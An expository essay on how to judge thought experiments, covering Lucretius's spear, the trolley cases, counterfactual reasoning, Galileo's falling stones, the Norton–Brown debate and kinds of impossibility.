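# Judging thought experiments: when an imagined case supports a conclusion and when it misleads

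## What a thought experiment is and what it can be used for

A thought experiment is an imagined case used to draw a conclusion about something beyond the case. Physicists, philosophers, economists, lawyers and theologians use them. The Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted coined the term in 1811, though the practice goes back to the earliest Greek philosophers. There is no agreed definition. Stuart (2020), in *Thought Experiments*, describes rival accounts that treat thought experiments as fictions, arguments or models, and starts instead from the phases that most thought experiments share: someone sets up an imaginary situation, "sees" what happens in it, and draws a conclusion.

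The scenario of a thought experiment is the imagined situation, as distinct from the text that describes it. A stipulation is anything the author declares to be true in the scenario. The verdict is the reader's judgement about the scenario, such as "she does not know" or "he may pull the lever". Philosophers call a verdict an intuition when it seems right before the reader has worked out any reasons for it. The conclusion applies the verdict to the target question, the real question the author wanted help with.

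### A spear at the edge of the universe

In *De Rerum Natura*, a Latin poem of the first century BCE, Lucretius asks whether space has an end. Suppose it does, and a traveller runs to the furthest point and throws a spear outwards. Either the spear flies on, so there was space beyond that point, or something stops it, and that thing lies beyond the supposed edge and takes up space itself. In both cases the traveller had not reached the end of space. If an opponent moves the edge further out, Lucretius says he will follow and ask again, "what becomes thereafter of thy spear?" He concludes that space has no boundary and goes on for ever.

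The verdict is hard to fault, but the conclusion fails, because a space can have no edge and still be finite. A circle is the simplest case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) points out, someone moving along it never reaches an end, yet its length is finite. In *Considerations on the Universe as a Whole*, Albert Einstein built up to the three-dimensional version by imagining flat creatures who live on the surface of a sphere and cannot leave it. When they lay measuring rods end to end in what they take to be a straight line, the line eventually closes on itself. Their world has a finite area and no edge.

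The same can be done in ordinary space, with strings of length r stretched from one point in every direction. If the geometry taught at school holds, the far ends of the strings lie on a surface of area 4πr², which grows without limit as the strings lengthen. In the "spherical space" that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann described in the nineteenth century, the area is always smaller than that. It rises to a maximum and then shrinks to zero, as the strings meet again at a point opposite the start. Such a space has a finite volume and no boundary. A spear thrown in it meets no wall and, given long enough, returns to the thrower from behind, so it could fly for ever, as Lucretius wanted, in a finite universe.

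Einstein thought that general relativity went further and made the real universe finite, but that has not held up either. Quanta Magazine's *Cosmologists Try a New Way to Measure the Shape of the Universe* (2025) reports that cosmologists still cannot say whether the universe is finite or infinite. Even a space with no curvature could close on itself, like a room in which anyone who walks out through the left wall comes in through the right. Scientific American's *We thought we knew the shape of the universe. We were wrong* reports that a flat universe has eighteen possible shapes, and describes a recent finding that loops through space could be two to six times shorter than the limit cosmologists had assumed. Lucretius may still be right that space is infinite, but his spear argument does not show it.

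### The trolley cases

The best-known scenarios in ethics began with a pair of cases in Foot (1967), *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one, and the tram will kill anyone on the track he takes. In the second, rioters will kill five hostages unless the court punishes someone for a certain crime. Nobody knows who committed it, but the judge could frame an innocent man and have him executed. Both the driver and the judge could save five people by sacrificing one. Foot assumed that the driver should steer towards the one workman and that most people would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man, and she wanted to explain the difference.

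One answer was the doctrine of double effect, the view that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to aim at it. Foot preferred the answer that the duty to aid is weaker than the duty not to injure. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would be injuring one man to aid others.

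The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson changed the story so that the driver no longer makes the choice. In her switch case, from Thomson (1985), *The Trolley Problem*, the brakes have failed, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by is standing next to a switch. He can throw it and kill one person, or leave it alone and let five die without killing anyone. On Foot's account, he ought to leave it alone. Thomson thought that he is permitted to throw it, and if she is right, Foot's explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

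The footbridge case comes from a 1976 paper by Thomson, according to Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020). You are on a bridge over the line, beside a very heavy man, and the only way to stop the trolley and save the five is to push him in front of it, which will kill him. Most people think it right to pull the lever in the side-track case and wrong to push the man, although both actions kill one person and save five (New Statesman, 2025). Thomson called this "a lovely, nasty difficulty".

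Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is the difficulty of explaining that difference. Many people now use the name for the question of whether to pull the lever at all, which Foot and Thomson both treated as the easy part. That question is a little harder than they supposed. *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (Dowding 2022) cites experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene in which one person in five disapproved of pulling the lever, and adds that Thomson later changed her mind.

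### How to judge a "what if"

Lucretius needed to know what would happen to a spear thrown at the edge of the universe. A counterfactual is a claim about what would be the case if something false were true. One way to judge it is to change one thing, keep as much else as possible the same, and see what follows. Deciding what to keep is hard, because a single change usually conflicts with several other beliefs.

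The philosopher Nicholas Rescher has an example that shows where the choices lie, and Goffi and Roux (2011), in *On the Very Idea of a Thought Experiment*, work through it belief by belief. Someone holds a rubber band and believes five things:

1. This band is rubber.
2. This band is not copper.
3. This band does not conduct electricity.
4. Rubber things do not conduct electricity.
5. Copper things conduct electricity.

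If we imagine that the band is copper, we must give up belief 2, and also belief 1, since the same thing cannot be wholly rubber and wholly copper. We can keep belief 4, because it concerns rubber things and the band is no longer one of them. But beliefs 3 and 5 now contradict each other. If we keep 5, we conclude that the band would conduct electricity, whereas if we keep 3, we conclude that it would not and that copper therefore does not always conduct.

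Logic allows both answers. Almost everybody gives the first, and Rescher's explanation is that it requires giving up less. Belief 5 is a general truth about copper that many other beliefs depend on, while belief 3 is a fact about one rubber band. Goffi and Roux conclude more generally that a thought experiment convinces people only if they agree on which of their beliefs to give up first. Two readers who rank their beliefs differently can accept the same scenario, reason correctly, and still reach different conclusions.

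In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis gave what became the standard rule for counterfactuals. Among the possible situations in which the "if" part is true, some are most like the real world, or "closest" to it. The counterfactual is true if the "then" part is true in those. For example, "if the band were copper, it would conduct" is true because a situation in which the band is copper and copper conducts is closer to the real world than one in which the band is copper and copper is an insulator. The second situation would require all the copper on Earth to behave differently.

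Sometimes the closest situations differ in outcome. If someone had tossed a fair coin that was in fact never tossed, would it have landed heads? Situations with heads and situations with tails seem equally close. Lewis therefore counts it as false that the coin would have landed heads, and also false that it would have landed tails. Stalnaker holds that neither claim is true or false. Neither view tells us how the coin would have landed, and that is the right result, because the question doesn't include enough information to settle it. The rule also doesn't specify what counts as "most like the real world", so that remains a matter of judgement.

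Readers also fill in unstated details when the question is a moral one. In the footbridge case, they assume without noticing that gravity works and the workmen want to live, as in the real world. But if the author stipulates that one man's body is certain to stop a trolley, readers have to drop something they believe about trolleys, and they may not all drop the same thing.

### Five uses and two kinds of refutation

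People build scenarios for quite different jobs. Dowding distinguishes five, and a single case can do more than one of them.

The most modest use of a thought experiment is to illustrate a claim. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen described a man whose legs are paralysed and who can move his arms well but is in great pain afterwards. Cohen's point was that people who care about equality want to make up for two different things. They would give the man a wheelchair even if he were as happy as everyone else, because he lacks a resource, and painkillers even though his arms work, because he lacks welfare. The example makes the claim easier to grasp but does not prove it.

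A thought experiment can also serve as an analogy. Thomson's violinist case, from 1971, is about abortion. You wake up to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to those of a famous unconscious violinist, who will die if you unplug him before nine months are up. Thomson judges that staying connected would be kind but that you have no duty to do so. If she is right, a right to life does not automatically include a right to use someone else's body, and a well-known argument against abortion has a gap. Thomson used the case only to show this gap, not to give a complete defence of abortion.

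In a comparison, the author takes two similar cases, reaches different verdicts on them, and looks for the feature that explains the difference. Thomson compared the switch case, in which a bystander can turn a trolley away from five people and onto one, with the case of a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up one healthy visitor for his organs. She tried out the explanation that the surgeon uses his victim and the bystander does not, where using someone means that the plan would fail if that person vanished just beforehand. She then changed the switch case so that the side track rejoined the main line and only the one man's body would keep the trolley from reaching the five. The bystander now needs him too, but Thomson still thought that turning the trolley was permissible, so she gave up the explanation as too simple.

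A fourth use is to test a general theory. In a story by Bernard Williams, a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless a man called Jim kills one innocent person. Williams's target was utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. Utilitarians must regard it as obvious that Jim should kill the one, with nothing for him to regret. Williams thought that this left out something important about Jim, though his complaint was not that the advice was wrong.

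We can also use a theory to correct the verdict on a case. Suppose five people are in a boat and one is on a rock, and a rescuer can reach only one of the two places. Most people would head for the boat. Dowding suggests that a committed egalitarian should instead equalise everyone's chances by rolling a die, with one face for the rock and five for the boat. That die would give the person on the rock a one in six chance and everyone in the boat five in six, so equal chances would require a coin, but the example still shows how a theory can be used to correct a verdict.

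The last kind of thought experiment is the structural model, which depends on the pattern of choices and hardly at all on the plot. David Estlund imagines two doctors, Slice and Patch. If Slice operates and Patch sews up the wound, the patient lives, which has value α. If only one of them acts, the patient suffers for nothing and dies, which has value β. If neither acts, the value is 0. Since α is far above 0 and β is below it, each doctor should act only if the other does. If neither does, the patient dies, yet it is hard to name a doctor who failed in a duty. Any group of people whose choices have the same pattern raises the same puzzle.

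Roy Sorensen, in *Precis of Thought Experiments*, classifies thought experiments differently. He argues that every thought experiment can fit one of two patterns, depending on the sort of claim under attack. To refute a claim that something must be so, an author describes a situation that the claim rules out and shows that it is possible. For example, Nietzsche argued that history must repeat itself endlessly, and Georg Simmel replied by imagining three wheels on one axle with a line drawn across them. The second wheel turns twice as fast as the first, and the third wheel's speed differs from the first's by a factor of pi. For the line to form again, the first and third wheels would both have to complete a whole number of turns at the same time. Pi would then have to be a ratio of whole numbers, which it is not, so the wheels never return to their starting position, even if they turn for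 ever.

To refute other claims, that something is possible, an author can suppose that it is so and show that this leads to a contradiction. The standard example is an all-powerful God who tries to make a stone too heavy for God to lift. Lucretius uses the same method when he supposes that space has an edge in order to show that it has none.

How strict a reader should be depends on these differences. Sheldon Krimsky wrote in 1973, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an imaginary experiment "should be judged on its specific purpose". If doctors found that no patient could have the condition Cohen described, he could use another illustration without weakening his argument. Simmel's wheels, however, have to be possible. They do not have to be likely, useful or buildable, because a claim about what must happen covers strange cases as well as ordinary ones. A strange case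 does not refute a claim about what is usually true. Someone who holds only that saving more lives is usually best can agree that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge and still hold that view.

When a thought experiment targets a claim that something is possible, its scenario need not be possible. Lucretius's argument does not fail just because nobody could travel to the edge of the universe. The points to check are whether the difficulty really comes from the opponent's claim and whether the author has considered every way the opponent could avoid it.

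Analogies and comparisons are the most demanding uses of a thought experiment because they depend on likeness between cases. The kidnapping in the violinist story resembles pregnancy after rape much more than pregnancy after consensual sex, a problem that Thomson saw and tried to fix with further cases. The footbridge case differs from the switch case in several ways at once: the agent uses his hands, the heavy man was never on the track, and the plan depends on the heavy man's body. A difference in verdict does not show which of these matters. With a structural model, the numbers have to match. If an operation by Slice alone did the patient some good, β would be above 0, each doctor ought to act whatever the other did, and Estlund's puzzle would disappear.

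Dowding, who classes these failures as problems of internal or external validity, observes that trouble often starts when people take a standard example out of the argument it was made for. Foot compared her tram case, whose verdict was meant to be uncontroversial, with a case about a judge. The tram case loses its point when people present it without that comparison, as a quiz about whether to pull a lever.

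### How imagining could teach anything

There is something suspicious about thought experiments, because it is unclear where their answers come from. As Sorensen describes the worry, a person sits down in an armchair without knowing the answer, shuts out all new evidence, imagines for a while, and gets up knowing it.

The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach argued that the knowledge we gain from a thought experiment comes from experience we already have. People pick up a lot of "instinctive knowledge" about how things behave, most of which they have never put into words, and a good scenario brings out the relevant part. Mach liked an example by the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin, who imagined a chain draped over a frictionless wedge whose two slopes differ in steepness. Most people are unsure whether the chain would slide. Stevin then imagined joining its ends with more chain hanging underneath.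 If this loop slid at all, it would slide forever, and people instinctively feel that this cannot happen, so the loop must stay still. The hanging part pulls equally on both sides, so the original chain must also stay still without it.

Goffi and Roux doubt that instinct is the right word. Medieval inventors drew up plenty of designs for perpetual motion, and in Stevin's day only engineers and scientists believed it was impossible. The chain therefore draws on a belief that people had to learn. Most of Mach's answer still holds after this correction, but the correction suggests being careful when a thought experiment goes beyond past experience. Experience is a good guide to how chains behave but a poor one to space as a whole, because Lucretius had no experience of that.

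The French physicist Pierre Duhem was harsher. On the usual reading, he held that a thought experiment can never replace a real one, and wanted to ban the practice from science and even from science teaching. Marco Buzzoni, a philosopher who has studied the exchange between the two men, thinks Duhem's position was milder. The harsh version would rule out work by Galileo, Newton and Einstein that physicists still rely on. It is a stronger objection in philosophy, where no laboratory experiment can check a judgment about the footbridge case. Some philosophers answer that a thought experiment needs no special justification, because it is just an ordinary argument presented as a story, and is as good or as bad as its premises.

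## Rewriting the story as an argument

If a thought experiment is an argument told as a story, a reader should be able to rewrite it as numbered premises and a conclusion. This is worth doing first, because the list shows what readers have to believe, besides the scenario itself, for the conclusion to follow. Authors rarely state these extra assumptions and often haven't noticed them.

### Galileo's falling stones

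Aristotle held that a body ten times as heavy as another falls ten times as fast. Galileo attacked this rule in *Two New Sciences* (1638), a dialogue in which Salviati speaks for Galileo and Simplicio for Aristotle. In the passage, which Fowler reprints in *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*, Salviati promises to refute the rule without any further experiment. Take a large stone and a small stone of the same material, he says in effect, and tie them together. Written out, the argument runs:

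1. A heavier body falls faster than a lighter one, in proportion to its weight. (Aristotle's rule)
2. The large stone falls at a speed of 8 and the small one at 4.
3. A slow body tied to a faster one holds it back, and the faster one hurries the slow one along.
4. So the tied pair falls slower than 8. (from 2 and 3)
5. The pair weighs as much as the two stones added together.
6. So the pair is heavier than the large stone and falls faster than 8. (from 1, 2 and 5)

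The pair cannot fall both slower and faster than 8, so something on the list is false. If we apply Aristotle's rule exactly, the large stone must weigh twice as much as the small one because it falls twice as fast. The pair then weighs one and a half times as much as the large stone and should fall at 12.

Galileo rejects line 1. Logically, we could reject line 3 (speeds average out) or line 5 (weights add) instead. Simplicio agrees to line 3 as soon as Salviati proposes it. Nobody in the dialogue states line 5 as an assumption, and Goffi and Roux suggest that it went without saying because people had used balances for thousands of years.

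The list also helps make sense of an odd exchange. Simplicio protests that the small stone adds weight to the large one and so should add speed. Salviati replies that it adds no weight in free fall. A handful of hemp makes a stone heavier on a balance, but if the two fall together, the hemp does not press on the stone, just as nobody can stab a man who is running away as fast as his pursuer. Salviati still accepts line 5, which the contradiction needs, because he goes on calling the pair the heavier body. His reply sounds like a denial of that line, but he denies only that one stone presses on the other during the fall. The argument works only if "weight" means weight on a balance in every line.

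Aristotle's followers could also have replied that his rule covers only natural bodies, and that tying two stones together with string does not make them one natural body. Then neither the rule nor the averaging of speeds would apply to the pair. Goffi and Roux credit this objection to the historian Alexandre Koyré.

Aristotle's view could be tested with real objects. It implies that if a heavy lead ball takes five seconds to reach the ground, a ball a tenth its weight should take fifty. By 1605 Simon Stevin, who devised the chain on the wedge, had dropped two such balls thirty feet onto a plank and heard them land with what seemed a single sound. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2007), in *On poor and not so poor thought experiments*, rank Galileo's argument among the best ever as a refutation of Aristotle, but think it has a serious flaw as a proof that all bodies fall at the same speed. Schrenk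 (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*, doubts that it even refutes Aristotle.

The doubt is reasonable, because a weaker version of Aristotle's rule is true in air. The heavier of two lead balls lands slightly ahead, by two finger-breadths according to Salviati, because the smaller ball has more surface for its weight and the air slows it more. Galileo's argument appears to refute this truth too. El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, quotes an example that shows where the argument goes wrong. Suppose two lead balls of different sizes fall until each reaches a steady speed. If we tie them side by side, the pair falls at a speed between the two. If we melt them into one ball, it falls faster than either, because it has less surface than the two had separately. The tied pair fits line 3, but it is heavier than the large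 ball and falls more slowly. The melted ball is heavier and falls faster, but it does not fit line 3. Someone who claims only that heavier balls fall faster than lighter ones can accept both results. Aristotle's claim that speed is proportional to weight is still wrong, as Stevin's plank showed.

### From "Aristotle is wrong" to "everything falls alike"

Galileo concludes that large and small bodies of the same material fall at the same speed. The six lines do not establish this, because they leave open the possibility that lighter bodies fall faster. As Häggqvist (2009) notes in *A Model for Thought Experiments*, Galileo therefore needs a second case, which starts from that assumption. Suppose the large stone falls at a speed of 4 and the small one at 8. Tied together, they should fall faster than 4, since the small stone pulls the large one along, and slower than 4, since the pair is heavier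 than either stone.

Giovanni Battista Benedetti gave a shorter argument in 1553. He imagined two equal bricks falling side by side at the same speed, then imagined them joined. There is no reason for either to slow the other once they are joined, so a brick of double the weight falls at the same speed as a single one.

Both routes assume that only weight could affect the speed. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2004), in *Galileo and prior philosophy*, describe real situations in which this is false. Air resistance depends on shape and surface, as the melted ball shows. Even in a vacuum, the Earth's pull is weaker higher up, so two identical balls dropped from different heights do not accelerate equally. Speeds can also be proportional to weights, as Aristotle thought, when balls sink slowly through a thick liquid, because the drag on each ball is then proportional to its speed. If two balls are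 the same size and one is twice as heavy after allowing for buoyancy, the heavier one ends up sinking twice as fast.

Those two balls would have to be of different materials, and Galileo's conclusion does not cover them. He limited it to bodies of the same "specific gravity", or density, a restriction that most philosophers who discuss the case leave out. El Skaf shows why the restriction matters. Galileo had already used the tied bodies in a manuscript of about 1590, when he believed that bodies in a vacuum fall at speeds proportional to their density. The thought experiment does not conflict with that belief. Joining two bodies adds their weights but averages their densities, so if we join a dense ball to a less dense one, the predicted speed of the whole lies between their separate speeds, as line 3 requires.

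Galileo needed further arguments, based on observation, to reach the law that all bodies fall at the same speed in a vacuum. In mercury, gold sinks while other metals and stones float. In air, a gold ball that has fallen 100 cubits is less than four fingers ahead of a copper one. The thinner the medium, the smaller the difference, so Galileo thought it "highly probable" that there would be none in a vacuum. He then compared a lump of lead with an inflated bladder of the same size. The longer they fall, the larger the gap between them, and the larger the ratio of the distance the lead has fallen to the distance the bladder has. If density were the cause, that ratio should stay the same, because the densities do. Galileo therefore attributed the growing difference to air resistance, which increases as a body speeds up.

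### A general form

Häggqvist proposes a general form for thought experiments that test a theory. Call the theory T, the scenario C, and some result that the theory predicts W:

1. C is possible.
2. If T is true, then W would be so in C.
3. W would not be so in C.
4. Therefore T is false.

In Galileo's case, T is Aristotle's rule, C is the tied pair of stones, and W is that the pair falls at a speed greater than 8. The assumption that weights add helps support line 2, and the assumption that speeds average out supports line 3.

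The argument fails without line 1. If C is true in no situation, the standard rule for counterfactuals makes both "W would be so" and "W would not be so" true by default, so lines 2 and 3 no longer conflict.

The form is useful because different criticisms apply to different lines. Suppose the argument is against utilitarianism, and the case is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting the organs. Here W is "the surgeon ought to kill the visitor". A critic who says that no surgeon could ever be in that position rejects line 1. A utilitarian who says that people would stop going to hospital, and that more of them would die, rejects line 2, because if so, utilitarianism does not imply W. Stipulating that nobody will ever find out can repair line 2, but it makes the scenario stranger, and readers may be less sure of the verdict in line 3.

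Someone can also deny line 3 outright and say that the surgeon should go ahead, as Häggqvist remarks hardline utilitarians sometimes do. The philosopher Donald Davidson had a more general distrust of thought experiments about what we would say in conditions that never arise. He was thinking of some well-known cases about the meaning of words. Häggqvist answers that Davidson misdescribed these cases, which concern what we, as we are now, should say about the imagined conditions, not what we would say if we were living in them.

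A physicist whose prediction fails can similarly conclude that the theory is wrong, that the apparatus is faulty, or that the theory doesn't predict what everyone thought it did. But the physicist can also rebuild the apparatus and try again, which isn't possible with the imagined case of the surgeon.

The form does not fit illustrations like Cohen's man with paralysed legs, which do not try to refute anyone. Timothy Williamson has proposed a different form, in which the target is always a claim that something must be so. Häggqvist objects that most of the claims people attack with thought experiments, such as Aristotle's rule about stones, are not of that kind. In *Thought Experiments, Fiction, and Free Logic*, Häggqvist adds that the recent proposals, including Williamson's, have concentrated on one family of cases, in which someone's well-supported belief is true only by luck.

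According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of the commonly accepted thought experiments in philosophy meets Häggqvist's standard, even though he requires only that people be justified in believing the premises, not that the premises be certainly true. A reader can still use the form to find which line of the argument is in doubt.

### Whether the argument is all there is

Norton claims in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that thought experiments in science already are arguments, disguised by picturesque details. He reasons that thinking cannot create knowledge of the world but can only rework what we already know, and that the only way he knows to do this without losing the truth is to argue, by strict deduction or by weighing probabilities. He says he has been able to rewrite every scientific thought experiment he has found as an argument, and that a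 single exception would refute him.

His most original argument starts from pairs of thought experiments with opposite results. Suppose a helicopter rotor pushes a mass m of air downwards every second at speed v. The lift is then mv. A rotor with twice the radius sweeps four times the area. If it turns at half the rate and has suitably shaped blades, the air moves at half the speed, so the rotor moves a mass of 2m each second. The lift is 2m × v/2, which is still mv. If we keep doubling the radius and halving the rate forever, we end with an infinitely large rotor that does not turn and still lifts the helicopter.

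The argument can also start with an ordinary rotor standing still, which gives no lift. However many times we double its size, it still gives none, so an infinitely large rotor at rest gives no lift either.

At least one of these versions must be wrong. Norton faults the one in which the rotor keeps its lift for assuming that endless doubling leads to something physically possible. Lift needs a current of air, and the infinite rotor does not produce one.

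Thought experiments can go wrong, so we can rely on them only if we can tell the good ones from the bad. Norton argues that what marks a good one must be in the thought experiment itself, not in its author's fame or its place on a list of approved cases. The mark must be a structure that good thought experiments share while their details vary. For example, it makes no difference whether Einstein's imaginary elevator is made of wood or brass. Norton calls a fixed structure with changeable contents a logic. So if thought experiments are reliable, some logic governs them, and he expects it to be one that logicians already know.

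This is less than it may seem, because Norton's idea of a logic is very broad and because good logic is not enough. Someone who accepts that endless doubling leads to a possible rotor can reason faultlessly to an absurd conclusion. Goffi and Roux similarly object that every argument has to respect logic, so respecting it cannot be what sets successful thought experiments apart. For Norton, the logic shows that a conclusion is as good as its premises, and we still have to check those one at a time.

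Another objection, from the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that people can also restate any real experiment as an argument, and nobody concludes that laboratories are unnecessary. But a laboratory supplies a premise that nobody had before, while every premise about the world in a thought experiment has to come from what somebody already knows or believes.

Michael Bishop objects that one thought experiment can correspond to two arguments. Einstein imagined a box with a clock inside it as part of an attack on quantum mechanics. Niels Bohr considered the same case, took into account what Einstein's own theory of relativity implies about clocks, and reached the opposite result, which Einstein soon accepted. Norton answers that the two men had two slightly different thought experiments. Häggqvist thinks it "wanton" to say that people who disagree about a case must be considering different cases. Someone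 judging the dispute has to settle how clocks behave, since the two lists of premises differ on that, and it hardly matters whether they belong to one thought experiment or two.

### Brown, Gendler and the mental-model account

Norton's main opponent is James Robert Brown, who thinks that a few thought experiments let us grasp laws of nature directly. On his view, these laws are relations between abstract things that exist independently of us, as some mathematicians believe numbers do. His favourite example is Galileo's thought experiment about falling stones. It refutes Aristotle's theory and replaces it with the right one without new data, and Brown holds that the new theory does not follow from the old data either.

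Norton asks how anyone could tell a true glimpse of a law from a false one. Brown replies that people trusted their eyes long before they knew how eyes work. Norton answers that they did know when their eyes were unreliable, such as in poor light or when judging distance with one eye shut. Nobody has a comparable list for seeing laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article, which Brown co-wrote, suggests that such a list could begin with being drunk or not paying attention. That would give us reasons to distrust some thinkers, but it would not help when two sober, attentive thinkers reach opposite results.

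The history of Galileo's example is also a problem for Brown. Galileo used the tied bodies in about 1590, when he believed that denser things fall faster in a vacuum. If the thought experiment let him see the law, he failed to recognize it for decades.

Tamar Szabó Gendler makes a more modest claim. She accepts that Galileo's case contains an argument, but thinks imagining the case does something the argument cannot. Aristotle's defenders could consistently reject the argument's conclusion in many ways, for example by saying that the speed of the pair depends on how firmly the stones are joined. Readers who imagine the stones ignore such options, and Gendler thinks they are right to. They ask themselves what they would expect to see and find they have an answer, much as people can judge whether a carpet would clash with green walls without reasoning from stated premises. In this way the thought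 experiment changes the concepts they use.

Norton agrees that thought experiments can change people's concepts, but says that plain arguments can too. Bertrand Russell, for example, showed that not every property defines a set by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is. Mathematicians had to change their concept of a set because of this argument, which can be followed without picturing anything.

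Norton also agrees that a contradiction does not tell us which belief to give up. He doubts that imagination is a better guide, and *On Thought Experiments* (2004) gives an example in which it misleads almost everyone. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, moving objects shrink in the direction of their motion. In Norton's example, a long rod is cut out of a metal plate, so that it exactly fits the slot it leaves. The rod then drifts towards the plate at a slant, staying parallel to the slot. Seen from the plate, the rod is moving, so it is shorter than the slot and goes through. Seen from the rod, the slot is moving and has shrunk, so the rod is too long to go through.

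The mistake is to assume that the two views are identical except that the rod and the slot have changed places, although the natural reaction is to doubt that the shrinking is real. Relativity also implies that a change of viewpoint rotates objects moving at a slant. The rod and the slot are parallel as seen from the plate but not as seen from the rod, and the angle between them lets the longer rod pass through the shorter slot. Few people question the assumption of symmetry until they see it written out in a list of premises.

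According to the mental-model account, developed by Nancy Nersessian and others, people who follow a thought experiment build a model of the situation and run it, instead of reasoning from sentence to sentence. For example, when told that a fork is left of a plate and a knife is right of it, most people picture the three in a row and see that the fork is left of the knife. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this one of the most promising accounts, though its supporters still have to explain how a model, which is not made of statements, can lead someone to change a belief.

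Norton is friendlier to this account than to Brown's. He points out that the row of cutlery is a template with three places, which any three objects could fill. A template with changeable contents is a logic in his broad sense. But he does not accept that running something in the mind is evidence in itself. He can easily imagine an electric motor driving a generator that powers the motor, with a shiny brass meter showing power to spare, but no such machine could work.

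Norton has the stronger argument, at least about science, but a reader does not have to agree with him to use the numbered list. Suppose Gendler is right, and people accept that the small stone slows the large one because they can almost feel the tug on the string. They still come away with a belief about falling bodies, which they can write down and check, and in the case of melted lead that belief is false.

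### Agreeing on what to give up

Rescher's rubber band forced a choice between beliefs, and Goffi and Roux's main condition for a successful thought experiment is that both sides rank their beliefs the same way when they face such a choice. The thought experiment must also test beliefs rather than things themselves, and the two sides must share background assumptions. Salviati and Simplicio share them, and so do both sides in the debate over Thomson's violinist when they argue in terms of rights. On this view, Galileo's argument works because Simplicio would rather abandon Aristotle's rule than deny that speeds average out or that weights add.

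Goffi and Roux use "success" to mean convincing the other side, which is different from being right. They imagine a community whose members all believe in a very bad being with exactly three hairs, one blue, one yellow and one red. Members could use thought experiments to convince each other of many things about this being, but the same thought experiments would not convince outsiders. The problem is not limited to strange communities. In the case of the rod and the slot, two readers who agree to give up the shrinking meet all three conditions but are both wrong.

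For each condition, Goffi and Roux give an example of a thought experiment that fails because it doesn't meet that condition. René Descartes imagined a world in which bodies retreat as fast as our hands approach them. We would never feel anything hard there, yet the bodies would still be bodies, so he concluded that hardness is not part of what a body is. Goffi and Roux object that he moves from how we can conceive of bodies to what bodies in our own world are like, so he is no longer testing beliefs.

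Goffi and Roux take their example of a missing ranking from Aristotle's *Politics*. Aristotle writes that if shuttles could weave and quills could play harps by themselves, craftsmen would need no assistants and masters no slaves. In Goffi and Roux's reconstruction, he believes that a tool cannot work by itself, that something else must therefore operate it, that a human being who does this is a worker or a slave, and that workers serve craftsmen and slaves serve masters. If tools can work by themselves, the other beliefs fail in turn, and none is weaker than the rest, so Aristotle cannot give up one and keep the others. Goffi and Roux think that this is why he dismisses the supposition as absurd.

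This may not be a failure. In the quoted passage, Aristotle himself concludes that masters would not need slaves, and the conclusion is easy to follow. The rubber band example required a ranking because two of the remaining beliefs contradicted each other. The tools example involves no such choice, since each belief depends on the one before it and must be given up if that one is. The example does damage Aristotle's larger claim that the relation between master and slave is natural, because it makes the need for slaves depend on what tools can do, but readers can see this without ranking any beliefs. Agreement on what to give up matters when a scenario ends in a contradiction, as Galileo's does, and much less when it only shows which beliefs depend on which others.

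## How possible and how realistic the scenario must be

The first line of Häggqvist's form is that the scenario is possible, and readers who dislike a strange case often dispute this. "That could never happen" is a poor objection until we know what kind of impossibility the critic means. There are at least four kinds, and some critics mean only that the scenario is unlikely.

### Four kinds of impossibility

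A scenario is contradictory if its description contains both a claim and its denial. A shape that is square and not square is contradictory. So is a square circle, once we add that squares have corners and circles do not.

Other scenarios contain no contradiction but are still impossible, in a way philosophers call metaphysical. Someone in 1700 could have told a story about water that contained no hydrogen, and thinking about the meaning of the word "water" would not have revealed a mistake. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that such a story is nonetheless impossible. Water is H₂O, so a liquid with a different composition would not be water, even if it looked and tasted the same. Boardman and Schoonen explain in *Core Imagination* (2025) that Kripke's argument seriously challenges the traditional view that we can learn what must be so just by knowing what our words mean.

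A scenario can also break a law of nature, as when a spaceship overtakes a beam of light. Many philosophers think the laws could have been different, so they count such a scenario as possible in the wider sense.

Finally, a scenario may be impossible only with present technology. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that copies a human brain cell by cell. In *A Response* (1987), he calls this "merely technically impossible", as opposed to "deeply impossible", like iron that floats.

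Possibility in these four senses has little to do with probability. A fair coin that lands heads a hundred times in a row breaks no law of nature and needs no new technology, although the chance is about one in 10³⁰. The trolley cases are also improbable, but the switch case is possible in all four senses.

Sometimes a dispute is entirely about which kind of impossibility applies. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a human but without conscious experience. Physicalists, who hold that everything about us is physical, must say that zombies are impossible. David Chalmers argued that we can conceive of zombies, that they are therefore possible, and that physicalism is false. The controversial step is from "conceivable" to "possible", because people in 1700 could conceive of water without hydrogen, even though it is impossible.

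### Reasoning from an impossibility

Under the standard theory, any counterfactual that starts from a contradiction is automatically true, because there is no situation in which the contradiction is true and the "then" part is false. Similarly, a teacher with no students can truthfully say that all her students passed. The theory treats metaphysical impossibilities the same way, because it has no situations in which, for example, water lacks hydrogen.

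Ordinary logic gives a similar result for contradictions. Suppose that a stone is heavy and not heavy. Then it is heavy, so it is true that the stone is heavy or pigs can fly. But the stone is not heavy, so pigs can fly. The same steps would prove anything else, including whatever a theory predicts, so a contradictory scenario cannot count against the theory.

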